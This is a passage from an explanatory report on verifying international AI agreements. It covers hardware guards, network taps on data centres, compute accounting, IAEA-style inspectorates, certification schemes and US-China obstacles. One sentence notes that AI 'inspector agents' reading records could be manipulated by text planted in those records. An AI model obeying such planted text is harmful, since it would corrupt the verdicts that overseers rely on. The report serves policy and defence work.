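Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use at high resolution, but they don't report how well it works. The prototype measures the chip from outside and isn't on its data path. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes FlexHEG as conceptual and recommends working on simpler offline licences at the same time. In April 2026, Ansari still described on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

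Since the guard design was proposed, NVIDIA has begun encrypting the links between GPUs. A guard could use this kind of encryption to control which chips may exchange data. But NVIDIA's version is part of its proprietary hardware, so it doesn't provide the independent guard that rival states would want.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million if developed independently of the chip makers. They divide it into an enclosure, an open-source guard, a reliable log of the chip's calculations, and programs that check the log against the rules. Their staffing estimates add up to at least 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. Ammann and Dalrymple call for a three-year programme of about $30 million, preferably with public support, to demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions and then hand the design to industry. Both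 figures are proposals, not committed funding.

The designers hoped to have the system ready by 2027, in time for the largest new data centres. If chip makers have to build the guard into new products, it will take longer. Petrie and Aarne would therefore begin by adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material to the AI servers that companies already own, a smaller job that they expect to take two to ten person-years.

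## Fitting monitors to data centres that already exist

Putting a guard processor beside every AI chip would take years, even if chip makers agreed to build it. In June 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a design that leaves the chips as they are and monitors the cables leading in and out of them. Naci Cankaya of MIRI wrote the paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), as a working draft and asked readers to point out its mistakes. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, the verifier is willing to steal the prover's models, and both have the best hackers in the world.

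Cankaya has in mind rules that go beyond a limit on computing. States might agree, for instance, to run only approved models and never to use them for fraud or covert influence campaigns. A FLOP total can't show whether anyone kept these rules, because a forbidden answer takes no more arithmetic than a permitted one. The system therefore has to record enough to identify every job the chips run.

### Why the design avoids new chips

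One reason is time, since Cankaya wants states to be able to install the monitors within weeks or months.

The other reason is that rival states may never be able to trust the same chip. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by altering only the impurities added to its silicon. This left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere are similarly doubtful about advanced chips in their report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. Nobody knows how to image tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical.

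The Oxford report also notes that inspectors can reliably image simple chips with larger features, so they might be able to check the simpler FlexHEG guard this way. Cankaya would still give much lower priority to processors that both rivals trust.

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own devices, and the devices check one another. The parts that both sides must inspect contain no logic. They are the optical splitter, the data diodes and the enclosures that stop anyone from bypassing the monitors. The splitter, which an inspector can examine under a microscope, uses fused glass fibres to send a copy of the light down a second cable. The diodes let information through in only one direction.

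### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose that somebody asks a chatbot a question. The request goes to a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips whose only connections to the outside are monitored cables. The recording then works like this:

1. A network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it, receives everything that crosses the pod's boundary. The question and the answer are in there, mixed with file transfers, maintenance commands and other people's requests.
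2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches. It runs no software that anyone could hack, and it doesn't interpret what it hashes.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier through equipment belonging to the prover, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again and evens out the timing. This removes any message that the tap might have hidden in the light.
4. Each side checks the other. The prover recalculates the hashes to make sure the tap sent nothing else, and the verifier's device confirms that the prover passed them on unchanged.
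5. The prover keeps the full traffic on site, with a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job.

The verifier now holds hashes that it can't read, but the prover can no longer change its records without producing different ones. At any later date, the verifier can ask for a check:

1. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated room inside the data centre.
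2. The prover supplies the stored traffic. If any is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed the check.
3. The room contains three small clusters of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each rebuilds the question and answer and runs the declared model again.
4. Each cluster then applies the agreed rules. It checks whether the model was an approved one, whether the job was really answering a request and not training, and whether the use was allowed.
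5. If the three clusters agree, a short result leaves the building. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes that were checked. Otherwise it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

If the clusters disagree, no result leaves, and the two sides investigate. A dishonest verifier could cause such failures on purpose, because each one reveals one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

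Each cluster can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation, even if nobody trusts them. A small, simple computer sends the chips the input but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised chip can't just copy it. The computer then compares the chips' output with the recorded one.

The number of random checks needed depends on the share of jobs that break the rules, not on the total number of jobs. As with opening sample chips to look for tampering, 3,000 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding a violation that affected 0.1% of jobs. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million requests. Rarer violations are much harder to find. If a state ran 1,000 forbidden requests a day on that fleet, 10,000 daily checks would have a 0.06% chance of finding one on any given day and about a 19% chance over a year.

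Monitors that miss some cheating may still deter some states. Cankaya argues that a government that wants to stay in the agreement can't risk being caught even once, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the damage from exposure exceeds the gain. But a state could test its methods of cheating on a copy of the equipment and use only those that reliably escaped detection.

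The figures also hold only if a check recognises every violation it meets. A program can easily tell whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a fraud takes judgement. Cankaya would give this task to "inspector agents", AI models that read the record and return a verdict, but concedes that text in the record might manipulate them. The Oxford report considers bringing in people for disputed cases. They would remember what they saw, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for several years.

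### Why a second run may give a different answer

Re-running a model can produce a different answer even if everyone is honest. A chip rounds each number to a fixed length, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. For example, a chip that kept only three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it started with 100, it would get 100.4 each time it added 0.4, round that down, and finish with 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model does a vast number of such additions for every word, and a tiny difference can change which word it picks. The rest of the answer then changes too.

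The verifier could simply tolerate small differences, but a dishonest prover might use that tolerance to hide information in normal-looking answers. Cankaya prefers to reproduce the rounding exactly. For that, the prover has to avoid programs in which the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first, and record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights of the model
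- how the prover divided the model among several chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together

Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this record, the checking clusters can imitate the original rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, using a program that isn't yet optimised for speed. A frontier model spread over many chips would be a much harder test.

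*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a related design that doesn't need an exact match. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of the recorded output. Better predictions leave less room for hidden results. This seems more practical for a company that can't control every detail of its software, though the verifier learns only the maximum amount of information that could have been smuggled out and can't prove that none was.

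### How much work could go unreported

Random checks cover only recorded traffic. A secret job that sent nothing through the monitored cables would leave no hash to check, so the verifier also needs a form of compute accounting, which Cankaya calls resource accounting. The re-runs help because they reveal each declared job's batch size and software, and therefore how hard the chips were working. This makes it difficult to overstate the compute used by a small job in order to hide a secret one.

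Cankaya's sensors are meant to detect hidden transmissions and don't measure computing. The Oxford report proposes adding measurements of power, heat, sound and vibration. Even detailed power readings can't reliably identify what a chip is calculating, but they put an upper limit on how much it could be calculating, since a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. Readings taken 1,000 times a second can also leak secret data, so the report favours recording totals for longer periods.

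Here is an invented example. A cluster has 10,000 chips, and its declared jobs account for 92% of the computing that the verifier expected from it over a year. The missing 8% is equivalent to 800 chips working all year. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they could have done

800 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

That equals the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the gap is big enough to hide something important, but it could also have an innocent cause.

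| Possible cause of the missing 8% | What the verifier would expect to find |
| --- | --- |
| Some chips were idle or broken | Lower power use, and repair records |
| Jobs crashed and had to start again | Power use without finished results, and records of the failed runs |
| The declared jobs ran inefficiently | Re-runs that show small batches or slow software |
| The verifier overestimated the cluster | A similar gap at other sites with the same equipment |
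| Somebody ran an undeclared job | Power use that none of the other causes explains |

Power readings would help to separate these causes. Suppose a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one 100. The cluster would have drawn about 6.5 megawatts on average if the 800 chips had been idle, and 7 megawatts if they had been busy. A good meter could easily detect that difference. The verifier would also have to predict the power needs of the declared jobs to within a few per cent, which is harder because chips draw more power when running some programs than others. It would help if the two sides agreed beforehand on how large a gap requires an explanation.

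The verifier can also make a pod fill its memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces and time the replies. If the replies are correct and fast enough, the pod has no room left for a hidden model at that moment. Filling the fast memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours, so an operator could accept this check only occasionally.

A secret job is also of little use if its results can't leave the building. Cankaya thinks that jammers and filters could keep hidden transmissions by radio, sound or power line below a few kilobits a second, but not stop them completely. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with 400 billion weights of 4 bits each would take about 50 years. The same channel could carry roughly 60 tokens of text a second, or 5 million a day. The limit would therefore do much more to keep a secretly trained model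 in the building than to prevent somebody from secretly using one there.

### Guards, cameras and joint checks

Anyone who could rewire the building unobserved could bypass the taps. Cankaya therefore wants constant monitoring of the people who enter, the devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and the perimeter of the site. The verifier's sensors would also check for suspicious radio signals and sounds, but would send nothing out of the building except an alarm. Cankaya considers tamper-evident seals useful but doesn't rely on them alone. The prover could insist that inspectors work in teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other, which would make them harder to bribe or recruit.

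Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, diodes and sensors. If examining a part properly would destroy it, the data centre should have a spare ready so that inspectors can take the original to a laboratory at short notice.

According to the Oxford report, inspectors would be busiest at the start, when they confirm what equipment the building contains and how it is connected. Afterwards they would return at random times, when the verifier challenged something, or when the operator wanted to change the hardware. Hardware changes could require many visits, since hardware faults often interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3, and every repair is also an opportunity to tamper. The report leaves the cost of supervising every repair to further research.

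The monitoring devices need checking too. If the verifier tests a device alone and then hands it over, the prover may suspect that the verifier has added something to it. The verifier may have the same suspicion if the prover tests it first. The Oxford report proposes a shared facility where engineers from both sides examine the same device at the same time. Both sides would also read the checking software before it runs, and attestation could then confirm that the machines had loaded that version. The verifier would keep some of its test questions secret so that the prover couldn't prepare for them. The report also suggests publishing the designs and paying outsiders who find flaws.

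A state may refuse to reveal where its military computing is located. For this case, the report suggests building a small data centre inside a shipping container, which both sides would check at the shared facility. The owner would then move it to a secret location and keep it in contact with the verifier. The report calls this idea highly speculative.

The two proposals differ on where to examine the prover's records. The Oxford report favours a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, which both sides would guard and either might be allowed to wipe in an emergency. A few such centres would be easier to protect than many, but the prover's secrets would have to be sent to them. Cankaya's main plan keeps the secrets on site but requires a heavily guarded room in every monitored data centre. Those rooms would need stricter protection than the servers around them, because the verifier's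 machines would handle the prover's weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Cankaya's arrangement looks simpler for a first trial at a single site, but the neutral centre may be safer across dozens of sites.

### Data centres whose security outsiders can check

Some of this equipment could be useful without a treaty. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes that operators of new data centres let outsiders check their security. Processors, GPUs and network chips can already attest to their identity and software, but only separately. Aarne would combine their reports into one system covering the whole building, then add access controls that third parties can verify and tamper-evident cameras that they can view.

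The cameras and access controls would help against forged reports like those of 2025, because forging them required physical access to the machine. A record of who approached each server would give outsiders some reason to trust that server's signature. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) similarly seeks assurance about the data centre where confidential virtual machines run.

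With such a system, a developer could show a regulator that it was continuously meeting its security requirements. It could also prove that a model runs with certain safeguards, or reasons in text that humans can read, without revealing the weights. Aarne expects operators to also want this for commercial reasons, since it would reassure customers and make placing servers abroad safer.

Aarne says much of the technology exists but still needs development and, above all, precise standards, because a government can't require something that nobody has defined. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a student project that Aarne supervised, reviews existing security standards as groundwork for minimum requirements.

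Aarne's system still depends on the chip makers' keys, so it would work better between a regulator and a company than between two rival states. But if companies installed the cameras and access controls to meet commercial demand, states could later add taps to buildings that already had much of the physical security Cankaya requires.

### Trials, costs and open problems

Cankaya's complete system has not been built, but some of its parts are in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps for lawful police surveillance. Nuclear inspectors have developed machines that measure a warhead, keep the measurements private and report only whether it passes. None of these examples shows that a tap would survive for years in a building run by a hostile state.

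Engineers are working on some of the missing technology. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from the timing and labels of network traffic. It uses a reprogrammable switch, but a treaty would probably require fixed circuits that neither side could alter. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether splitters can copy the light in the fastest data-centre cables without disrupting them. It has also run early experiments on filling and wiping memory.

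The question about splitters matters most for training. Scher and Thiergart calculated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a pod can answer requests with little outside traffic. A large training run needs many pods that constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the verifier would have to monitor the much faster connections between them or draw the boundary around the whole cluster. The design is therefore closer to being able to check how a state uses its models than how it trains them.

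AI agents are another difficulty. The Oxford report warns that its scheme can't fully verify jobs in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because information can enter and leave by many routes. A tap would record what an agent sent and received, but not what happened on the other computers it contacted.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the guarded room, because the verifier's machines would no longer need to handle the prover's data. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Even at that speed, proofs could be used to check a random sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, out of the fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A model 100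 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same result, if proving time continues to grow as it did in the experiment. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback because they can't yet reproduce the rounding of AI chips exactly.

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the 4 million H100s that Baker and colleagues priced at $120 billion, those targets would be less than $12 billion and less than $1.2 billion. The actual cost depends partly on how much traffic the taps must handle, and Cankaya lists the make-up of that traffic as an open question.

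Cankaya also asks whether recording every job is too ambitious. A simpler system that tracked only power and traffic volume could give warnings sooner, though it couldn't show which model was running or why. According to the Oxford report, focused work could produce monitoring devices in as little as several months and a robust system within a few years. Physical inspections need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart say these could begin immediately if states let inspectors in.

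## International agencies and certificates that cross borders

A monitor on a data centre's cables may show that a state's records don't match its declaration. Somebody then has to question the state and decide what happens next. Four designs would give that job to different bodies:

- Governments could create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.
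- Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organisation that would certify whole countries.
- Ansari would start with domestic rules, add enforcement between pairs of states, and finish with a treaty.
- Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture for the AI Age* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme of scores and portable certificates. The Forum is an American think tank, and AIWS stands for its AI World Society programme.

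| | IAEA-style inspectorate | Certified countries | Ansari's sequence | AIWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | States that join a treaty | Founding states, then others that meet the standards | One state, then two, then many | Governments, companies and institutions that volunteer |
| Who appoints inspectors | The agency, though states can refuse individuals | Open | Open; probably each state, then a treaty body | AIWS accredits laboratories and uses separate auditors |
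| Who would hold signing keys | The agency, for its own devices | National regulators | Regulators, then both states, then several governments | The AIWS secretariat |
| How parties settle disputes | Talks, the agency's board, limited arbitration | Open | Open | An independent appeals panel |
| What a finding triggers | A report to the UN Security Council | Trade bans | Domestic penalties, then export controls, then treaty measures | A lower rating or suspension |

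The row on keys is an inference from how each body would work, since none of the four designs includes a detailed plan for keys. In all four, the chip makers would still hold the keys at the root of every attestation. The international body would need its own keys to sign readings from its monitors, its list of approved software and any certificates it issued.

### An inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency

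For a state without nuclear weapons, the IAEA's checks work roughly like this:

1. The state declares its nuclear facilities and sends an itemised list of the material in each, with its type, quantity, form and location.
2. The agency does the accounts for each facility. It takes the opening stock, adds arrivals, subtracts departures and compares the result with the closing stock.
3. Inspectors visit to count items, take measurements and check the agency's seals and cameras.
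4. Analysts compare all this with news reports, scientific papers, satellite images and information from other states. They reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.
5. If the inspectors find a breach, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 member states. The board can order the state to put things right, and it reports the breach to all members and to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

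In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools the IAEA uses. The counterpart to the IAEA's itemised list would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve soon because no international body has the power to demand such an inventory.

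The accounting would be simple. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 12,000 and scraps 1,500. Inspectors should find 60,500. If they count 60,100, the operator has to explain the missing 400. This is easier than accounting for nuclear material in a plant that processes powders and liquids, where measurement errors always leave some doubt. But the count shows only that the chips are there. Inspectors would need the monitors or guard processors described earlier to learn what the chips had been used for.

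AI versions of two other IAEA tools could start without a treaty. States sometimes give the IAEA more information than they have to, such as extra trade data, and Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly publish incident reports and the results of attacks they commission on their own models. The IAEA also runs a database that collects public information twice a day and tags it by country and facility. An algorithm ranks the items by relevance, and an analyst then confirms or discards each one. Krawec considers a public version for AI the most practical of the three tools, because independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. It would be a good source of leads, but it would miss any project that a state kept out of the news.

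The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on training compute as a stand-in, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on it.

Ansari also points out that detectors at a border can pick up radioactive material but not AI chips, and that a thief can copy a model's weights but not uranium. The nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

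The nuclear precedent is weakest for the United States and China, where an AI agency would have to do its most intrusive work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. As recognised nuclear powers, the United States and China choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The IAEA's record in other countries is therefore poor evidence that these two would accept intrusive inspections by an AI agency.

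The United States and China also have vetoes in the Security Council. After the IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, but when the board reported Syria in 2011, the Council took no action. An analysis in Lawfare uses the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia to argue that anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" must plan for such problems. It also covers the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has a similar structure. An AI treaty would need a consequence for breaches by the United States or China that neither could veto, such as releasing the other side from its own limits.

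The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but a state can also obstruct inspections by rejecting individual inspectors. This right gives the state some protection against spies, but in 2023 Iran used it to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI agency would probably have to grant the same right, because its inspectors would work close to valuable models, but it could limit abuse by capping the number of refusals. Under the standard nuclear agreement, a state can take many disputes to arbitration, but not a finding by the IAEA's board that the state has failed to account for its nuclear material.

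Even a flawed inspectorate is better than none. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and states deal with suspected violations by consulting each other. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)*, the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of the convention until defectors exposed the programme.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

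The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would certify that a country has adequate rules for civilian AI and enforces them. It would not inspect developers itself. Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise the plan in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, where they suggest that a few major states could found the organisation and agree on its standards. One standard would commit members to ban imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified countries. Another could require them to stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

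Civil aviation shows how this kind of pressure can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines. In 2015 it publicly flagged serious problems with Thailand's supervision, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO's finding gave other governments a reason to act, even though ICAO had no police force and could not fine anyone. Thailand reformed its system, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

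The approach would put more pressure on a small country that needs chips and customers from certified states than on a large country with its own chip industry and home market. If the United States founded the organisation and China stayed out, China could start a rival one with different standards. The two blocs might then ban each other's products, and neither would learn more about what the other was doing.

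The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether the engineers who designed a car used a model from an uncertified country. Attestation could help with an online service, because its servers could report which model they run, but a finished car has no record of the models used to design it. The ban would be more practical if it covered only AI services and products that contain a model.

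A national regulator could collect attestations and audit reports from its country's companies and pass only its verdicts to the international organisation. This would protect trade secrets, but the organisation would have to trust the regulator, so it should at least examine the evidence behind some randomly chosen cases. Trager and colleagues don't say who would appoint these examiners or hear a country's appeal. ICAO uses its own audit teams, which seems a better model than letting each country choose its examiners.

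An approved regulator can still make wrong decisions. Authorities around the world accepted American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX largely because they trusted the American regulator, which had left much of the approval work to Boeing.

The plan also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which Trager and colleagues expect to need different rules. This exclusion makes agreement easier, but a government could move a forbidden training run into a military programme and keep its certificate. The organisation would therefore be better at raising standards for companies than at reassuring rival states.

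### From domestic rules to a treaty

Ansari proposes that governments act in three stages rather than wait for an ideal treaty. The first stage uses what regulators can get now, such as cloud companies' billing records, checks on customers' identities and software that recognises AI training from a chip cluster's behaviour. The second adds export controls, location checks and attestation between pairs of states. The third is a treaty with formal inspections and specialised hardware, which Ansari expects to take six to eight years or more.

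The model for the first stage is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments agree on common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance without a treaty. Bank customers have long split large payments into small ones to stay below reporting limits, and AI developers could split training runs similarly. Ansari cites a calculation that somebody could hide the training of BLOOM, an early open language model, as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. If those runs were spread across cloud companies in ten countries, no single regulator would see the total, so regulators would have to share information across borders even at the "domestic" stage.

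Ansari says the sequence follows the history of nuclear governance, which moved from agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dates don't fit this very well, because states signed the treaty in 1968, four years before SALT I first limited the two superpowers' arsenals. A better precedent is how the United States supplied nuclear technology to other countries in the 1950s. Its bilateral agreements let it inspect how buyers used the technology, and it later handed many of those inspections to the IAEA. The United States could likewise check its AI chip customers itself at first and later give the work to an international agency. That would still not show how to get two rivals to inspect each other.

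Some evidence favors beginning with pairs of states. According to *Who watches the watchers*, a forum post that compares arms control agreements, two-party agreements provided for more inspection, while broader ones gave members more opportunity to consult but weaker powers to inspect. If so, two states that moved from a bilateral agreement to a broader treaty might lose some of their inspection access.

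An AI treaty could have rival countries inspect each other while an international agency also inspects them and reports to everyone else. Brazil and Argentina have a similar arrangement for nuclear sites. Since 1991, they have had a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's sites, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well.

Ansari leaves the design of the institutions to later research, but warns that countries will reject any system in which one state controls enforcement. Control matters most for the keys. At the first stage, each regulator could hold its own keys. By the third, every use of a key that can switch off chips would need approval from several governments, as in the licensing scheme for guard processors. Research for the later stages also needs to begin before the earlier ones are complete. Ansari wants governments to start agreeing now on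 standards for chip registries, customer checks and secure hardware, because the treaty would depend on them.

### Trust ratings and a passport for AI systems

The AIWS scheme would score an AI system from 0 to 100 on eight standards, including safety, human oversight, privacy and security. For each standard, assessors would give three marks out of ten: one for the system's design, one for how it works in practice, and one for independent evidence. The score for a standard is:

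0.25 × design + 0.35 × operation + 0.40 × evidence

The evidence would include outside testers' attacks on the system, audits of its fairness and privacy, incident records and the completeness of its logs. The developer would assess itself first. An accredited laboratory would then examine the code and logs, a separate auditor would check the evidence, and a panel would set the final score, all in about 16 weeks. A system with 80 points or more could receive a "trust passport", valid for 12 months unless a major change or serious incident prompted a new assessment. Other members would accept the passport instead of repeating the assessment, subject to their own laws.

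Under the marking rules, a claim that nobody has independently verified can earn at most six out of ten. A system with no verified claims could therefore score no more than 60, which is too low for a passport.

But a single total can hide a serious weakness. Security counts for 12% of the score, so a system that scored zero on security could still reach 80 if it averaged 91 on everything else. For high-risk uses, the rules set minimum marks for safety, human oversight, and fairness and truthfulness, but not for security. A country that relied on the passport would need to see all eight scores.

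The scheme doesn't list signed hardware reports as evidence, though they would fit it well. The passport could contain the hash of the tested model, so that a customer abroad could check it against the server's attestation. Since even a trivial correction changes the hash, AIWS would have to decide which changes need a new assessment. It would also have to sign each passport to prevent forgery, and publish a list of withdrawn passports so that developers couldn't keep using them.

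AIWS would also rate countries. A country with at least 75 points would become a full partner, and the others would accept its members' passports. A country with 60 to 74 would get partial recognition. The plan is to test this on Japan and Vietnam in 2028 and have them recognise each other's passports in June 2029. Yet the Boston Global Forum expects Vietnam to score only 45 to 60, which would qualify it for partial recognition at best. The Forum also expects to agree on the final scores with the governments concerned. Letting a government correct mistakes is fair, but if a score needs the government's consent, it is partly negotiated.

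AIWS members that falsified evidence would face immediate suspension and a permanent public record, but could appeal to an independent panel within 30 days. AIWS has no legal authority, so a suspended company could keep selling its system. The penalty would harm the company only if governments or customers came to value membership.

A shorter introduction to the scheme, *Boston Global Forum's AIWS Trust Architecture (2026)*, describes the standards board as "under formation" and its list of members as illustrative. The first passports are scheduled to go out three months before the board's inaugural meeting. China isn't among the partners named in the plan, and the national score includes the quality of democratic debate about AI. The scheme might eventually help companies sell to friendly countries, but it isn't designed to resolve suspicions between rival countries.

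### Accepting another country's certificate

The passport depends on mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's audit or certificate without repeating the work. This saves money and limits how many people see a developer's secrets. Both countries need similar standards, confidence in each other's auditors, and a quick way to announce that a certificate is no longer valid.

AI certificates are far from meeting the first condition. *Closing the AI Trust Gap (2026)* compares ten ways of governing AI, including the EU AI Act, a consumer label, a professional certification and a set of Microsoft tools. A company that passes one has shown something quite different from a company that passes another. Even two audits required by law may not match. An Illinois audit checks a developer against its own framework, so a European regulator can learn little from it about compliance with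 EU rules.

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which began in 1998, is a working precedent from computer security. Its members, more than 30 countries, accept each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory tests the product, a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, and the authorities periodically review one another. A manufacturer can therefore have a product tested once and sell it in many countries.

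China and Russia don't belong to the arrangement. In 2014 its members stopped automatically accepting certificates above the second of seven levels of testing, except for products tested against requirements that the members had written together. They had previously accepted general certificates up to the fourth level. A group of European countries kept a separate agreement for higher levels, which covers security chips.

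Those chips do much the same job as the root of trust in an AI chip, and certified ones have had serious security flaws. In 2017 researchers showed that a widely used program in security chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, created keys so weak that an attacker could calculate the secret key from the public one without touching the device. The chips had passed demanding certification in Germany, and other countries relied on them. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

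In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab disclosed another flaw in Infineon's chips, which let someone with physical access and laboratory equipment extract a key. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. Mutual recognition can spread one laboratory's mistake to every country that accepts its certificate, but making each country repeat the test might not have helped here, since many evaluations missed the same flaw. Paying researchers to attack certified products with new methods would probably be more useful.

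Countries could accept some kinds of evidence about AI from abroad more easily than others. A regulator in Tokyo can check a chip's signature without trusting the regulator in Paris, but it would have to either read the approved software itself or rely on the French review. Judgements about whether a company is well run would be the hardest to accept from abroad, because they depend on interviews and documents that a second regulator may never see.

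Countries could start by recognising one another's test results for a particular model, identified by its hash, and leave recognising assessments of whole companies until later. They would also need a shared list of withdrawn certificates and broken chips. Without one, a server that failed a check in one country could still pass in another.

### The institutes' network and the United Nations

Several governments already employ people who could do some of this testing. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members share methods and run joint exercises in which several institutes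 test the same models on the same tasks and compare the results.

The network has no right to enter a data centre, demand a model or punish a developer. An individual institute may have better access, usually because a company agrees to provide it. Ansari notes that the British institute evaluates models before release by agreement with developers, not under a legal mandate. It can verify how a model behaved in its own tests, but it can't compel a developer to hand over every model or prove that the model it tested is the one in use.

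The joint exercises could nevertheless help make mutual recognition possible. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, they can find out whether the questions, the settings or the marking caused the difference. Regulators need to know this before they accept each other's tests.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI, both limited to non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess existing research, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate science, and write an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. Its first meeting was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue that the UN must lead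 on AI governance and want the Dialogue to produce action.

The panel can report that a verification method works, and the Dialogue can encourage governments to adopt it, but neither can inspect anything or check whether a government's declaration is true. The Dialogue includes countries outside the institutes' network, such as China, so governments could use it to agree on what a hardware inventory or test certificate should contain. They would still have to give another body the power to check those documents.

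## What stands in the way between states

Any organization with the power to check declarations about AI would need the consent of the United States and China, which also have the most to hide from each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a demanding agreement between the two and examines what could prevent it.

Under this agreement, each state would declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing on covered chips. Monitors would follow these runs, and conducting one without declaration or monitoring would be a breach. National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat under joint control would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site when evidence suggested a breach.

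The agreement would only give each government warning of the other's largest projects, without limiting the size of either state's models. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful. Daley leaves the threshold open. If it were 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the Illinois law, 30,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach it in about 96 days. Monitors would have to notice a hidden run of that size within three months to warn the other state before the model was trained and copied.

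### Access that reassures also reveals

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The talks failed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

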